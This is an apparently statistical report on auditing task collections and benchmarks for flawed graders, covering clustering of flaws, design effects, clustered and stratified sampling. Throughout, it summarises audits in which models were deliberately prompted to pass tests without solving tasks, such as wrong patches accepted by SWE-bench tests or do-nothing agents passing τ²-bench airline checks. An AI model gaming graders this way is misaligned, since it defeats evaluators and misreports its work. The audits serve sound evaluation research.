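Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large, but the share of the variance that lies between benchmarks, ρ, is only about 0.08. It is this small because most of the variance comes from the mix of flawed and sound tasks inside SWE-bench Pro V2, where 77 of the 100 tasks had no confirmed exploit. One benchmark can have fifteen times the flaw rate of another without making ρ large, as long as flaws are a minority in both. Knowing which benchmark a task comes from helps an auditor guess whether it is flawed, but the auditor still has to inspect the task.

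### Software projects and task difficulty

The clearest evidence against strong clustering comes from a different part of Rajan's audit. He took the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in stored order and excluded one whose reference fix did not pass, leaving 22 tasks from the astronomy library astropy and 27 from Django. He gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, each issue, the tests a fix had to pass and part of the reference fix, and had it try to write a wrong patch that would pass the tests. He counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix when he ran both on the same inputs.

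Five of the 22 astropy tasks were hackable (22.7%), as were six of the 27 Django tasks (22.2%). For families defined by project, ρ is practically zero. This makes sense for flaws in the tests, since each task has its own tests.

Two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence for a general conclusion. The sample was not random, and it included so few tasks that the true flaw rates in astropy and Django could still differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

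Other flaws in the same 500 tasks follow different patterns. *UTBoost* found log-parser errors mostly in Django and SymPy tasks, while the harness fault that Wang and colleagues exploited affected nearly every task, whatever its project. So ρ for SWE-bench Verified could be close to zero, moderate or undefined, depending on which layer of code contains the flaw. A single value for the whole benchmark would combine flaws that cluster differently.

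*Veritas* reports confirmed defects by benchmark and type of grader, not by software project, so it doesn't show how strongly defects cluster within projects. Its tests of SWE-bench Verified covered 140 tasks from nine projects. The only two tasks whose results changed between repeated runs both came from SymPy, which suggests clustering, but two tasks are far too few to estimate a correlation.

The breakdown by type of grader in *Veritas* is also hard to interpret:

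| Benchmark | Type of grader | Tasks with confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 27 of 82 (33%) |
| τ²-bench | Comparison of databases and actions | 57 of 146 (39%) |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written checks for each task | 36 of 106 (34%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final state of the container | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Tests on the final state of the container | 3 of 39 (8%) |

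For the two terminal benchmarks, the table counts only tasks on which the reference solution worked in the researchers' setup. Tests on the final state appear to do best, but the challenge used on them was also the weakest. The researchers altered output files in generic ways, such as deleting a record or multiplying a number, without first reading what the tests checked. Each type of grader appears in only one or two benchmarks, and the challenges differed between benchmarks, so the effect of the grader can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

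A more useful clue comes from τ²-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents for airlines and banks. Its grader works partly by comparing the final database with the one that the reference solution produces. On 24 tasks, all in the airline domain, the reference solution changes nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes this comparison. On 23 of them, there is no other check. One general rule in the grader thus produces flaws in one domain, where the correct outcome of some requests is to leave the database unchanged.

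Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited 2,001 of the 2,438 software tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection mined from GitHub. Two families of language models judged every relevant test condition in these tasks. If either flagged a condition that might reject a correct fix, a model wrote an alternative fix, and the condition counted as faulty only if it rejected a fix that the models judged reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected correct work. The researchers also reviewed 79 randomly chosen tasks that had passed the audit and found the same problem in two.

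Zhang and colleagues break these errors down by difficulty and cause, not by project. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small base model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This 54-point gap is far larger than the half-point gap between astropy and Django, but the flaws partly cause it, since a model will rarely pass a task whose tests reject correct fixes. About half of the cases judged faulty involved behaviour not requested in the issue, and about a fifth each involved unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices. Here too, tests that share no code contain the same kinds of mistake.

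Wrong patches that passed the tests were much less concentrated. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing patches for tasks that had survived the first part of the audit, and 26% were demonstrably wrong. This share was between 19% and 36% at every difficulty level. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one that was wrong. A low pass rate can therefore help an auditor find tests that are too strict, but it helps much less in finding tests that are too lenient.

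### Why audits of the same tasks disagree

Audits often report very different flaw rates for similar tasks, which affects any estimate of clustering. For example, Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five collections in which models work at a command line. Three models that could not see the grader's code tried to pass each task without solving it. A language model then read the successful attempts and classified 75% of them as hacks. By this measure, 323 tasks (16%) were hackable, with 238 from the SETA collection and 85 from the Terminal-Bench family.

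In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figure was 13 of 89 tasks, or 15%. Wang and colleagues also audited an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench and earned reward on nearly all of its tasks. They let BenchJack study the scoring code and look for a fault in the shared harness, a method that finds flaws affecting the whole benchmark. Zhong and colleagues gave their models one task at a time and no view of the code, which mostly reveals shortcuts in individual tasks.

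The share of tasks found to be hackable also depends on how much effort goes into the audit. Zhong and colleagues later selected 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that a model could solve honestly, 28 of which (36%) had proved hackable in the first audit. Given three new attempts at each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 56% of the tasks while trying to cheat, though about 10% of its successful attempts were honest solutions.

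Rajan found a similar effect on his 49 tasks from astropy and Django. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22% were hackable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, he found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three separate runs, an average of 58%, and 35 different hackable tasks across all three. The best single run found 83% of those 35. When Rajan withheld the excerpt from the reference fix, the average fell to 32%.

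Different methods can also find different flaws. On DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks, but *Veritas* reports defects in 34%. *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from the reference fix and found 36 tasks where an incomplete fix still got full marks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan told an AI agent to look for weaknesses, but it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. He then corrupted the reference outputs for 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, although his earlier attacks had not broken any of the five.

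Missed flaws can make clustering look weaker than it is. Suppose a tenth of the families are wholly flawed and the rest are sound, so the true ρ is 1. If the reviewer notices half of the flaws, at random, the flawed families appear half flawed and the calculated ρ is 0.47. If the reviewer notices only 15% of the flaws, the calculated ρ is 0.14.

However, misses aren't always random. A reviewer who overlooks a fault in a shared grader once may overlook it on every task. The whole family then looks sound, and the audit underestimates the number of flawed families instead of the share of flawed tasks inside them. The attackers who could not read the KernelBench grader made 49 attempts and found no sign of a weakness that was present every time.

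## How does clustering change the precision of an audit?

Reading 50 tasks from one generator usually takes less time than reading one task from each of 50 generators, because the auditor has to learn the code and set up the software only once. Choosing some families and then reading several tasks from each is called cluster sampling. If tasks in a family share flaws, the later tasks provide partly redundant information, so the estimated flaw rate is less precise than the number of tasks suggests. The loss of precision depends on the number of tasks per family and on the intra-family correlation, ρ.

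### Where the extra variance comes from

Suppose an auditor draws *a* families at random and reads *m* tasks in each, for a total of n = a × m tasks. Each task scores 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and the average score is the estimated flaw rate. For now, assume that all families are the same size and that the auditor notices every flaw.

A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their n variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, which measures how far two scores tend to be high or low together. Two tasks from families drawn independently have a covariance of zero. For two tasks from the same family, write pᵢ for the flaw rate of family i. The chance that both tasks are flawed is then the average of pᵢ² over all families, compared with p² for two unrelated tasks. The difference is the variance of the families' flaw rates, or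 the between-family variance. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the intra-family correlation:

ρ = between-family variance / p(1 − p)

Each pair from the same family therefore has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Every task has m − 1 companions from its own family in the sample, which makes n(m − 1) such pairs. Adding everything up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[n p(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρ p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

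The first factor, p(1 − p)/n, is the variance for independent tasks, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The statistician Leslie Kish gave this formula in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Dividing the number of sampled tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision.

If all flawed families have the same within-family flaw rate q, the average of pᵢ² is πq², which equals pq, so ρ simplifies to (q − p)/(1 − p). When p is much smaller than q, ρ is nearly equal to q.

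Even a low correlation matters when m, the number of prompts per template, is large. In an example from Kaur, 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the sample is only as precise as an independent sample 29% of its size.

### Eight families of fifty tasks

In the two invented collections, the 5% flaw rate comes from 10 wholly flawed families out of 200 (A) or from 100 families that are each a tenth flawed (B). An auditor who draws 8 families and reads 50 tasks in each gets the following results:

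| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Between-family variance | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| ρ | 1 | 0.053 |
| Design effect | 50 | 3.6 |
| Effective sample size of the 400 tasks | 8 | 112 |
| Standard error of the flaw rate | 7.7 points | 2.1 points |

With 400 independent tasks, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

In A, checking one task in a family shows whether the other 49 are flawed. The estimate can only be a multiple of 12.5%, including 0%, so it is never close to the true 5%.

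In B, each additional task from the same family adds less information. An auditor who read all 4,000 tasks in the 8 families (500 in each) would still have a standard error of 1.8 points, because those families may not have the same average flaw rate as the other 192. With a fixed number of families, the effective sample size can't rise above a/ρ, which is 152 here.

### Families of unequal size

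Generators often differ greatly in how many tasks they contribute. If an auditor reads whole families, or a fixed percentage of each, the number of tasks read per family varies too. A family with *m* tasks in the sample contributes m(m − 1) correlated pairs, so a family ten times as large contributes about a hundred times as many. The *m* in the formula therefore has to be an average that gives large families more weight:

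m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ = m̄(1 + CV²)

Here mⱼ is the number of tasks read in family j, m̄ is the unweighted average of mⱼ across families, and CV is the standard deviation of mⱼ divided by m̄.

Suppose nine families contribute 20 tasks each and one contributes 820, so nearly everything the auditor learns comes from the one large family. The plain average family size is 100, but m̃ is 676. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 35, whereas using the plain average would give about 6.

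The plain average of group sizes is a reasonable approximation only if the sizes don't differ much, though Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, follows Kish in calling it reasonable when sizes differ. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, simulated samples with 1 to 16 observations per group. The plain average was 3.8 and the weighted average was 8.5, and using the plain average understated the standard deviation of the result by 29%.

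The weighted formula assumes that ρ is the same in every family and that a family's size is unrelated to its flaw rate. The second assumption could easily fail for generators. A team may test its most heavily used generators especially carefully, or a simple generator may produce many tasks because it checks so little.

An auditor can avoid the problem by reading the same number of tasks in each family. But if every family is equally likely to be selected, a task in a small family is more likely to be sampled than a task in a large one, and the plain average of the scores describes the average family instead of the average task. In one of Noonan's datasets, weighting each group equally instead of each row lowered a measured share from 89.1% to 84.1%. The usual solution is to draw families with probability proportional to their size and then read the same number of tasks in each, which gives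 every task the same chance of selection.

### Sample sizes for a margin of two points

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the flaw rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If tasks are independent and the flaw rate is 5%, the auditor must sample 1.96² × 0.0475/0.02², or 457 tasks.

For B, multiplying by the design effect of 3.58 gives about 1,640 tasks, or 33 families of 50.

For A, the same calculation gives 457 families, but the collection has only 200. The formula assumes an endless supply of families, whereas an auditor who has read most of a collection is uncertain only about the rest. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying A's variance by (200 − a)/199, which reduces the requirement to 140 families. At 50 tasks per family, that would be 7,000 tasks, although in A one careful reading per family would give the same precision. The correction helps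 B less, reducing 33 families to about 29, because the auditor reads a smaller part of the collection.

If an auditor assumed a collection was like B and read 33 families, but it was actually like A, the margin would be nearly 7 points instead of 2. Planning a cluster sample therefore requires a rough estimate of ρ before the main audit starts.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A small pilot audit can provide an estimate of ρ, as long as it includes at least two tasks from each family. Suppose an auditor reads 10 tasks in each of 20 families from collection B and finds 10 flawed tasks, spread like this:

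| Flawed tasks among the 10 read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The standard method, analysis of variance, compares two quantities. The mean square between families (MSB) is m times the variance of the families' observed flaw rates, which is 0.068 here. The mean square within families (MSW) is the average variance of the scores inside a family, or 0.046. If families made no difference, the two would be about equal. The estimate of ρ is

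(MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW] = 0.048

which is close to the true value of 0.053. The closeness is luck. If the 10 flawed tasks had come from 10 different families, the estimate would have been −0.05. Negative estimates are common when the true correlation is small, and analysts usually treat them as zero.

A rough formula for the standard error of the estimate of ρ is (1 − ρ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √(2/[m(m − 1)(a − 1)]). It assumes normally distributed data, so it is only a guide for rare flaws. For this pilot it gives about 0.05, which is as large as ρ itself. Plausible values of ρ therefore run from 0 to about 0.15, and the main audit could need anywhere from 10 to 77 families. A pilot of 80 families would halve the standard error but would take 800 tasks, about half as many as the main audit. The pilot tasks can count towards the final sample if the auditor drew them by the same method.

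In collection A, the same pilot would include no flawed family about a third of the time, and the auditor then couldn't calculate ρ. Otherwise, the pilot's estimate of ρ would be exactly 1.

When families vary in size or in how strongly their tasks resemble each other, the estimated effective sample size also depends on the formula used to calculate the correlation. Noonan grouped about 14,000 sentences by the news document they came from and scored how hard each was for a program that recognises names. At one cutoff, analysis of variance gave a correlation of 0.063, while an estimate based on the variance of the documents' counts gave 0.037. For samples of about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents, these correlations predicted effective sample sizes of 372 and 497, respectively. When Noonan drew such samples repeatedly and measured the spread, the effective size was 485.

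### Clustered standard errors

Once the audit is complete, the auditor can calculate the precision from the sample itself, without estimating ρ first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced the method to the evaluation of language models, after social scientists had used it for years. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to know how reliable a model's benchmark score is when the questions come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage. If s is the score on a question and s̄ the overall average, the clustered standard error is

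√[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

An equivalent calculation is easier to do by hand. The auditor adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. In the pilot, families average 0.5 flawed tasks, so the square is 0.25 for each of 18 families, 2.25 for the family with two flaws and 6.25 for the family with three. The squares sum to 13, and √13 / 200 gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the auditor ignored the families.

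Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions per group (average) | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (arithmetic problems, each in several languages) | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

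The design effect is the square of the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors, and it ranges from 1.2 for RACE-H to 9.3 for DROP. For MGSM it is 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) later found even stronger clustering in program-generated questions. It tests models on industrial maintenance with questions generated from symbolic rules, which play much the same role as generators. For 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was only as precise as around 130 independent questions. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for clustering widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate the leading models.

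Repeated runs of the same question can be just as redundant. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked most of their models 225 questions about cultural values, repeating each question 30 times at a setting that makes the answers nearly deterministic. They calculated that treating each of these models' 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

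All these figures measure how similar models' scores are within a group, not whether flawed tasks tend to occur in the same group. A model can fail every question from one rule because it doesn't understand the rule, even if all the questions are sound. The figures show that generated questions can be highly redundant for scoring models, but an auditor can't use 0.9 as an estimate of ρ for flaws.

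*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's formula with a mixed-effects model, which assumes the same correlation within every group. The two can disagree when some groups are much more uniform than others, so a disagreement is a useful warning that this assumption may not hold. An auditor might see such a disagreement in a collection where some families are wholly flawed and others only slightly.

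Published results often lack the information needed for this correction. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on the safety of leading models, Kaur found none that reported how strongly the results depended on each other. She recommends publishing either ρ or the effective sample size. She also warns that the effective sample size describes only variance, so using it in a formula for independent trials, such as the rule for samples with no flaws, gives only a rough answer.

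Whether to use a clustered standard error also depends on how the auditor drew the sample. Didenko and colleagues cite a result by the economist Alberto Abadie and his co-authors that correlation within groups is not enough to justify one. This result matters for audits that draw tasks individually.

### Why the errors mislead when there are few families

A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and its reliability depends mainly on the number of families, not the number of tasks. With 8 families of 50 tasks each, the calculation uses only 8 squared totals, one per family. The resulting estimate varies a lot from sample to sample and tends to be too small, partly because the auditor measures each family's deviation from an average that includes that family.

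Didenko and colleagues report that the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller advise having at least about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, they write, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Anglin tested several methods of calculating confidence intervals in simulations of a text classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, with a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly redraws whole groups from the sample and measures how much the result changes. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time.

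A simple correction worked better. It divides by the design effect and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of groups. With 20 people, this raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%. For 8 families, the multiplier is 2.36, so a typical margin of error in collection B would be 4.9 points instead of 4.0.

The correction doesn't make the interval reliable in an audit of A. About two thirds of samples of 8 families contain no flawed family. In those samples, the estimated flaw rate and its clustered standard error are both zero, so the interval still has zero width after the standard error is multiplied by 2.36. When the sample contains one flawed family, the estimate is 12.5% with a standard error of 11.7 points. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate of 5% in only about a third of audits.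 Anglin's simulated people differed gradually in accuracy, so her results are too optimistic for collections in which a few families are wholly flawed.

Noonan derives a guarantee that needs no estimate of ρ and holds for any number of independent groups, even if every group is completely uniform. This generality makes the margin very wide. For 8 equal families, the same reasoning guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the true flaw rate is at most 43 percentage points above the estimate.

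### One collection, several design effects

A collection's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, so a single published figure won't apply to every estimate. Noonan studied cutoffs, such as the score that 90% of observations fall below. The precision of an estimated cutoff depends on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of it, which can differ from how similar their scores are.

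One of Noonan's examples uses 25,028 rows from 500 questions. Each row contains the beginning of a model's solution and a score for its chance of success. Near the 90% cutoff, the correlation within questions was 0.495. With a weighted average of 61 rows per question, this gives a design effect of 30.8 and an effective sample size of 812. For the average score, the correlation was 0.599, and the same calculation would give a design effect of 37.

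Noonan then redrew whole questions thousands of times and measured how much the share below the cutoff varied. This gave an effective sample size of about 1,300, compared with the formula's prediction of 812. The prediction was probably too low because questions with more rows tended to have lower scores, which breaks the formula's assumption about group sizes. Among questions with 40 to 60 rows, the prediction was nearly right. The measured result also depends on how ties are handled. Two thirds of the scores were exactly zero, and Noonan added small random amounts to break the ties. With the ties left in, clustering raised the standard deviation by only 9%, instead of more than fourfold.

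In the sample of news sentences, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents gave the same precision as 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. In another dataset, the scores of questions about the same paragraph were roughly uncorrelated, but whether they fell above the 90% cutoff had a correlation of 0.064. An auditor who gives each task a numerical quality score and counts the tasks past some limit should therefore estimate ρ from the yes-or-no results, not from the scores.

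Design effects also vary widely in comparisons between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines score differences between pairs of models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as groups. For nine pairs of neighbouring models, the median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5 because the gap between those two came mostly from particular subjects. The estimates are uncertain with only 14 groups, but every pair was compared on the same questions and subjects.

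In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models name in their answers, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. Clustering made comparisons between models more precise, however, because every model answered the same prompts.

An auditor who compares two kinds of generator has to estimate the design effect within each kind. For one comparison between two sets of prompts, *Who Gets Named* reports a design effect of 3.83 when calculated within each set but 5.35 when the sets were pooled, because pooling counted the difference between the sets as clustering. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same problem for a model that judges each item several times. The model's verdicts on an item agree partly because some items really are correct and others are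 not. If a language model reviews each task ten times, the auditor should therefore measure how far its mistakes repeat on flawed tasks and, separately, on sound ones.

A last invented collection shows how much this can matter for flaws. Of its 200 equal families, 10 accept any answer to any task, and another 100 reject correct work on a tenth of their tasks. It combines the flaws of A and B without overlap. An auditor who reads 50 tasks in each of 8 families can estimate three rates from the same sample:

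| Rate to estimate | True rate | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 5% | 1 | 50 | 8 |
| False rejections | 5% | 0.053 | 3.6 | 112 |
| Flaws of either kind | 10% | 0.5 | 25.5 | 16 |

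## When does clustering leave the needed sample unchanged or make it smaller?

An auditor who reads 50 tasks in each of 8 families gets an imprecise estimate because the sample leaves out the other 192 families. Clustering does not increase the number of tasks needed if the auditor draws tasks one at a time from a full list of the collection, and it can reduce that number if the auditor reads a few tasks from every family.

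### Drawing single tasks from a full list

Suppose a collection contains N tasks, K of them flawed, and the auditor draws a simple random sample of n. Every possible set of n tasks is then equally likely. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y items from x. There are C(N, n) possible samples. A sample with exactly k flawed tasks combines k of the K flawed tasks with n − k of the N − K sound ones, so the chance of drawing k flawed tasks is

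C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The formula contains the size of the collection, the number of flawed tasks and the size of the sample, but nothing about families. Collections A and B both have 100,000 tasks, 5,000 of them flawed, so a random sample of 400 is exactly as likely to contain 10 or 30 flawed tasks in one as in the other. The standard error of the estimated flaw rate is

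√[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)]

which is 1.09 percentage points in both collections. Whatever the value of ρ, the auditor needs no extra tasks.

Tasks from the same family are equally alike in both kinds of sample, but they appear together much less often in a random sample of tasks than in the cluster sample of A, which has a design effect of 50. Two tasks drawn at random from A share a family only 0.5% of the time, and these pairs have a covariance of 0.0475. The other 99.5% of pairs have a covariance of −0.00024, which is negative because, once one task has come from a flawed family, only 9 of the other 199 families are flawed. Weighted by how often they occur, the two covariances cancel almost exactly. The remainder produces the factor (N − n)/(N − 1), the finite-population correction.

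The yes-or-no gate works the same way. A clean random sample of 59 tasks rules out a flaw rate of 5% in A as well as in B, as long as the reviewer notices every flaw.

The proof needs a fixed list of tasks and a random draw from it. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from finite populations*, call this the design-based approach, in which the population's values are fixed and only the selection is random. Ideally the list contains every member of the population once and nothing else. Two generator seeds can produce the same problem, so an auditor has to decide whether to count duplicates as one task or two. A training run that generates tasks as it goes, as *RLVE* does, has no list in advance, but the auditor can log every task the run used and sample from the log.

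Using a clustered standard error on a simple random sample makes the audit look less precise than it is. A random sample of 400 tasks from A has two tasks per family on average, and the clustered formula would typically give a standard error of about 1.9 points, when the true one is 1.09. The gap grows with the sample size, and with 4,000 tasks the true standard error is 0.34 points but the clustered formula gives about 1.6. An auditor who relied on it would keep reading tasks long after reaching the required precision.

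### Claims about families that don't exist yet

Clustering again increases the needed sample if the auditor reads only some of the families or wants to draw conclusions about families that nobody has written yet.

Suppose a laboratory has bought collection A and wants to know what flaw rate to expect from the supplier's next generators. The 200 existing families are now a sample of the supplier's work. Even an auditor who read all 100,000 tasks would know the supplier's long-run flaw rate only to within a standard error of √(0.0475/200), or 1.5 points. For B, the figure is 0.35 points. If the auditor reads a random sample of 400 tasks instead, sampling error raises the standard error to 1.9 points for A and 1.1 for B. The clustered formula above also gave 1.9 for A, so it is correct for estimating the supplier's long-run flaw rate, though not for estimating the rate in the collection itself.

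The ordinary standard error still applies to new tasks from the existing generators if the settings and weights stay the same, because fresh seeds add no new families. If a difficulty schedule changes the settings, the sample may provide little information about the new tasks, and neither formula accounts for that.

Claims about future families also depend on which layer of code will be new. Suppose A's 200 generators use 20 parsers, each shared by ten generators, and one faulty parser accounts for all ten flawed families. If the next batch will have new parsers as well as new generators, the auditor has seen only 20 independent pieces of work. The standard error for the supplier's flaw rate is then 4.9 points, even after reading every task. A random sample of 400 tasks still estimates the existing collection's flaw rate with a standard error of 1.09 points.

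All these figures assume that the supplier keeps working in the same way. If the supplier hires new programmers or uses a different language model to write the generators, the flaw rate may change, and standard errors calculated from the old collection don't account for that.

Miller's clustered standard errors for reading benchmarks concern a wider claim of this kind, about how well the models' scores would carry over to similar passages outside the benchmark. The models answered every question, so their average scores on the benchmark itself had no error from sampling questions.

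### Does correlation or the sampling plan decide?

Economists traditionally justify clustered standard errors on the grounds that members of a group resemble each other. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for clustering depends instead on how the researcher drew the sample and, in an experiment, assigned treatments. Resemblance, they argue, is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the researcher estimates a population average from a random sample of individuals, they write, clustering makes the confidence intervals "unnecessarily conservative, possibly by a wide margin".

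*When should you cluster standard errors?*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, uses an example to show that correlation within groups is not enough reason to cluster. Three referees review a study of wages. One wants the standard errors clustered by local labour market, another by industry and the third by age group, because wages are probably correlated within each. If the data are a random sample of workers from the population of interest, the researcher doesn't need to cluster by any of them. If the researcher first drew 100 towns and villages and then sampled people within them, clustering by town or village is right, because the country has other towns and villages that the sample missed. Similarly, an auditor who draws a random sample of tasks doesn't need to cluster by generator, parser or container image.

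In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) tested the argument by simulation. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, with a treatment effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average in 95% of the samples. The clustered intervals contained it in practically all of them, because the clustered standard errors were about seven times as large. The clustered errors would have been correct if the 100 groups had been a random draw from 1,000. The sample would look the same in either case, so a researcher needs other information to know whether the population contains groups that the sample missed.

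Many samples fall between these extremes, with a large share of the groups but not all of them. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is then a weighted average. If f is the share of families in the sample, it is

f × (variance with every family in the sample) + (1 − f) × (clustered variance)

They derived this for treatment effects, but it also works for a flaw rate. Suppose an auditor reads four tasks in each of 100 of A's 200 families, and the clustered standard error is about 2.2 points. If the auditor sampled all 200 families, the error would be zero, because each flawed family would appear in its true proportion. Sampling half the families halves the clustered variance, so the correct standard error is √(0.5 × 0.022²), or about 1.5 points.

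The correction can be large. Abadie and colleagues used census data on 2.6 million people from every US state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico to estimate the difference in earnings between people with and without some college education. Their correction reduced the clustered standard error from 0.0269 to 0.0035, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.0012.

To compute this weighted average, the auditor needs to know how many families exist. Registered generators are easy to count, but the auditor may have trouble counting the separate pieces of grading code they share. Startz and Steigerwald (2023) warn in *Inference and extrapolation in finite populations with special attention to clustering* that the right correction can depend on quantities that are hard to observe, in which case the researcher can only bound the variance.

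*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to empirical practice, comes closest to a reply. It describes the sampling argument, without claiming it is mistaken, but keeps to the traditional account, in which the data are one outcome of a random process and the aim is to learn about that process. On this account, the ten flawed families in A are partly bad luck, and the same supplier could have produced six or fifteen. Abadie and colleagues agree that clustering is needed on this view even in a random sample of individuals, but they object that the view forces researchers to assume a particular structure for the random errors.

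Which standard error an audit needs depends on the decision it informs. A laboratory that wants to know how many of the 100,000 tasks it owns are flawed needs the ordinary standard error, which the hypergeometric proof justifies without any assumption about how the flaws arose. If the laboratory is deciding whether to order more generators from the same supplier, it needs the clustered standard error. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) makes a similar distinction for experiments on people from a sample of clusters. Researchers can ignore the clustered sampling if they want the average effect among the people they sampled, but not if they want the effect in a population that includes the clusters they left out.

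### Reading a few tasks from every family

In a stratified sample, the auditor draws tasks from every family. With proportional allocation, each family contributes the same fraction of its tasks, so a sample of 400 from 200 equally sized families has two tasks from each. The share of the sample that comes from flawed families therefore no longer varies by chance.

The variance of a single score, p(1 − p), has a part between families, ρp(1 − p), and a part within families, (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). Stratifying removes the first part from the sampling error, so the variance of the estimated flaw rate is approximately

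(1 − ρ) × p(1 − p)/n

and the design effect is about 1 − ρ. The resemblance within families that makes a cluster sample less precise therefore makes a stratified sample more precise. The formula is approximate because it ignores small finite-population corrections.

The next table compares three ways to draw 400 tasks. It gives standard errors, in percentage points, for both the existing collection and the supplier's long-run flaw rate.

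| Sampling plan | A: this collection | B: this collection | A: supplier's long-run rate | B: supplier's long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.89 | 1.14 |
| 50 tasks in each of 8 families | 7.7 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 tasks in each of 200 families | 0 | 1.06 | 1.54 | 1.12 |

The table's figures for the 8 families leave out the correction for having read 4% of the families. This correction would lower the errors for the existing collections by about 2%.

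To estimate the flaw rate to within 2 points at 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs 457 tasks in either collection. A stratified sample needs about 433 in B. In A, sampling one task from each of the 200 families gives the exact rate. The cluster sample of A needed 7,000 tasks.

An auditor who draws a stratified sample of two tasks from each of F equal-sized families can estimate its standard error by hand. The standard error is √D/(2F), where D is the number of families with one flawed and one sound task in the sample. In B, D would average about 18, which gives √18/400, or 1.06 percentage points. In A, D would be zero. Sampling only one task per family takes less work but doesn't allow this calculation, because it can't show how tasks differ within a family.

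Unlike a cluster sample, proportional stratification doesn't require an estimate of ρ beforehand, because it is almost never less precise than a simple random sample. If ρ is close to zero, stratifying brings no benefit.

How much stratifying would reduce the sample in real collections depends on ρ. In the example of one wholly flawed and twelve mildly flawed Reasoning Gym generators, ρ is 0.50 and stratifying by generator halves the sample needed. For Prime Intellect's four software datasets, ρ is about 0.17 and stratifying by dataset would cut the sample by about a sixth. The reduction is about 8% for the four benchmarks that Rajan attacked, and almost nothing for his astropy and Django tasks.

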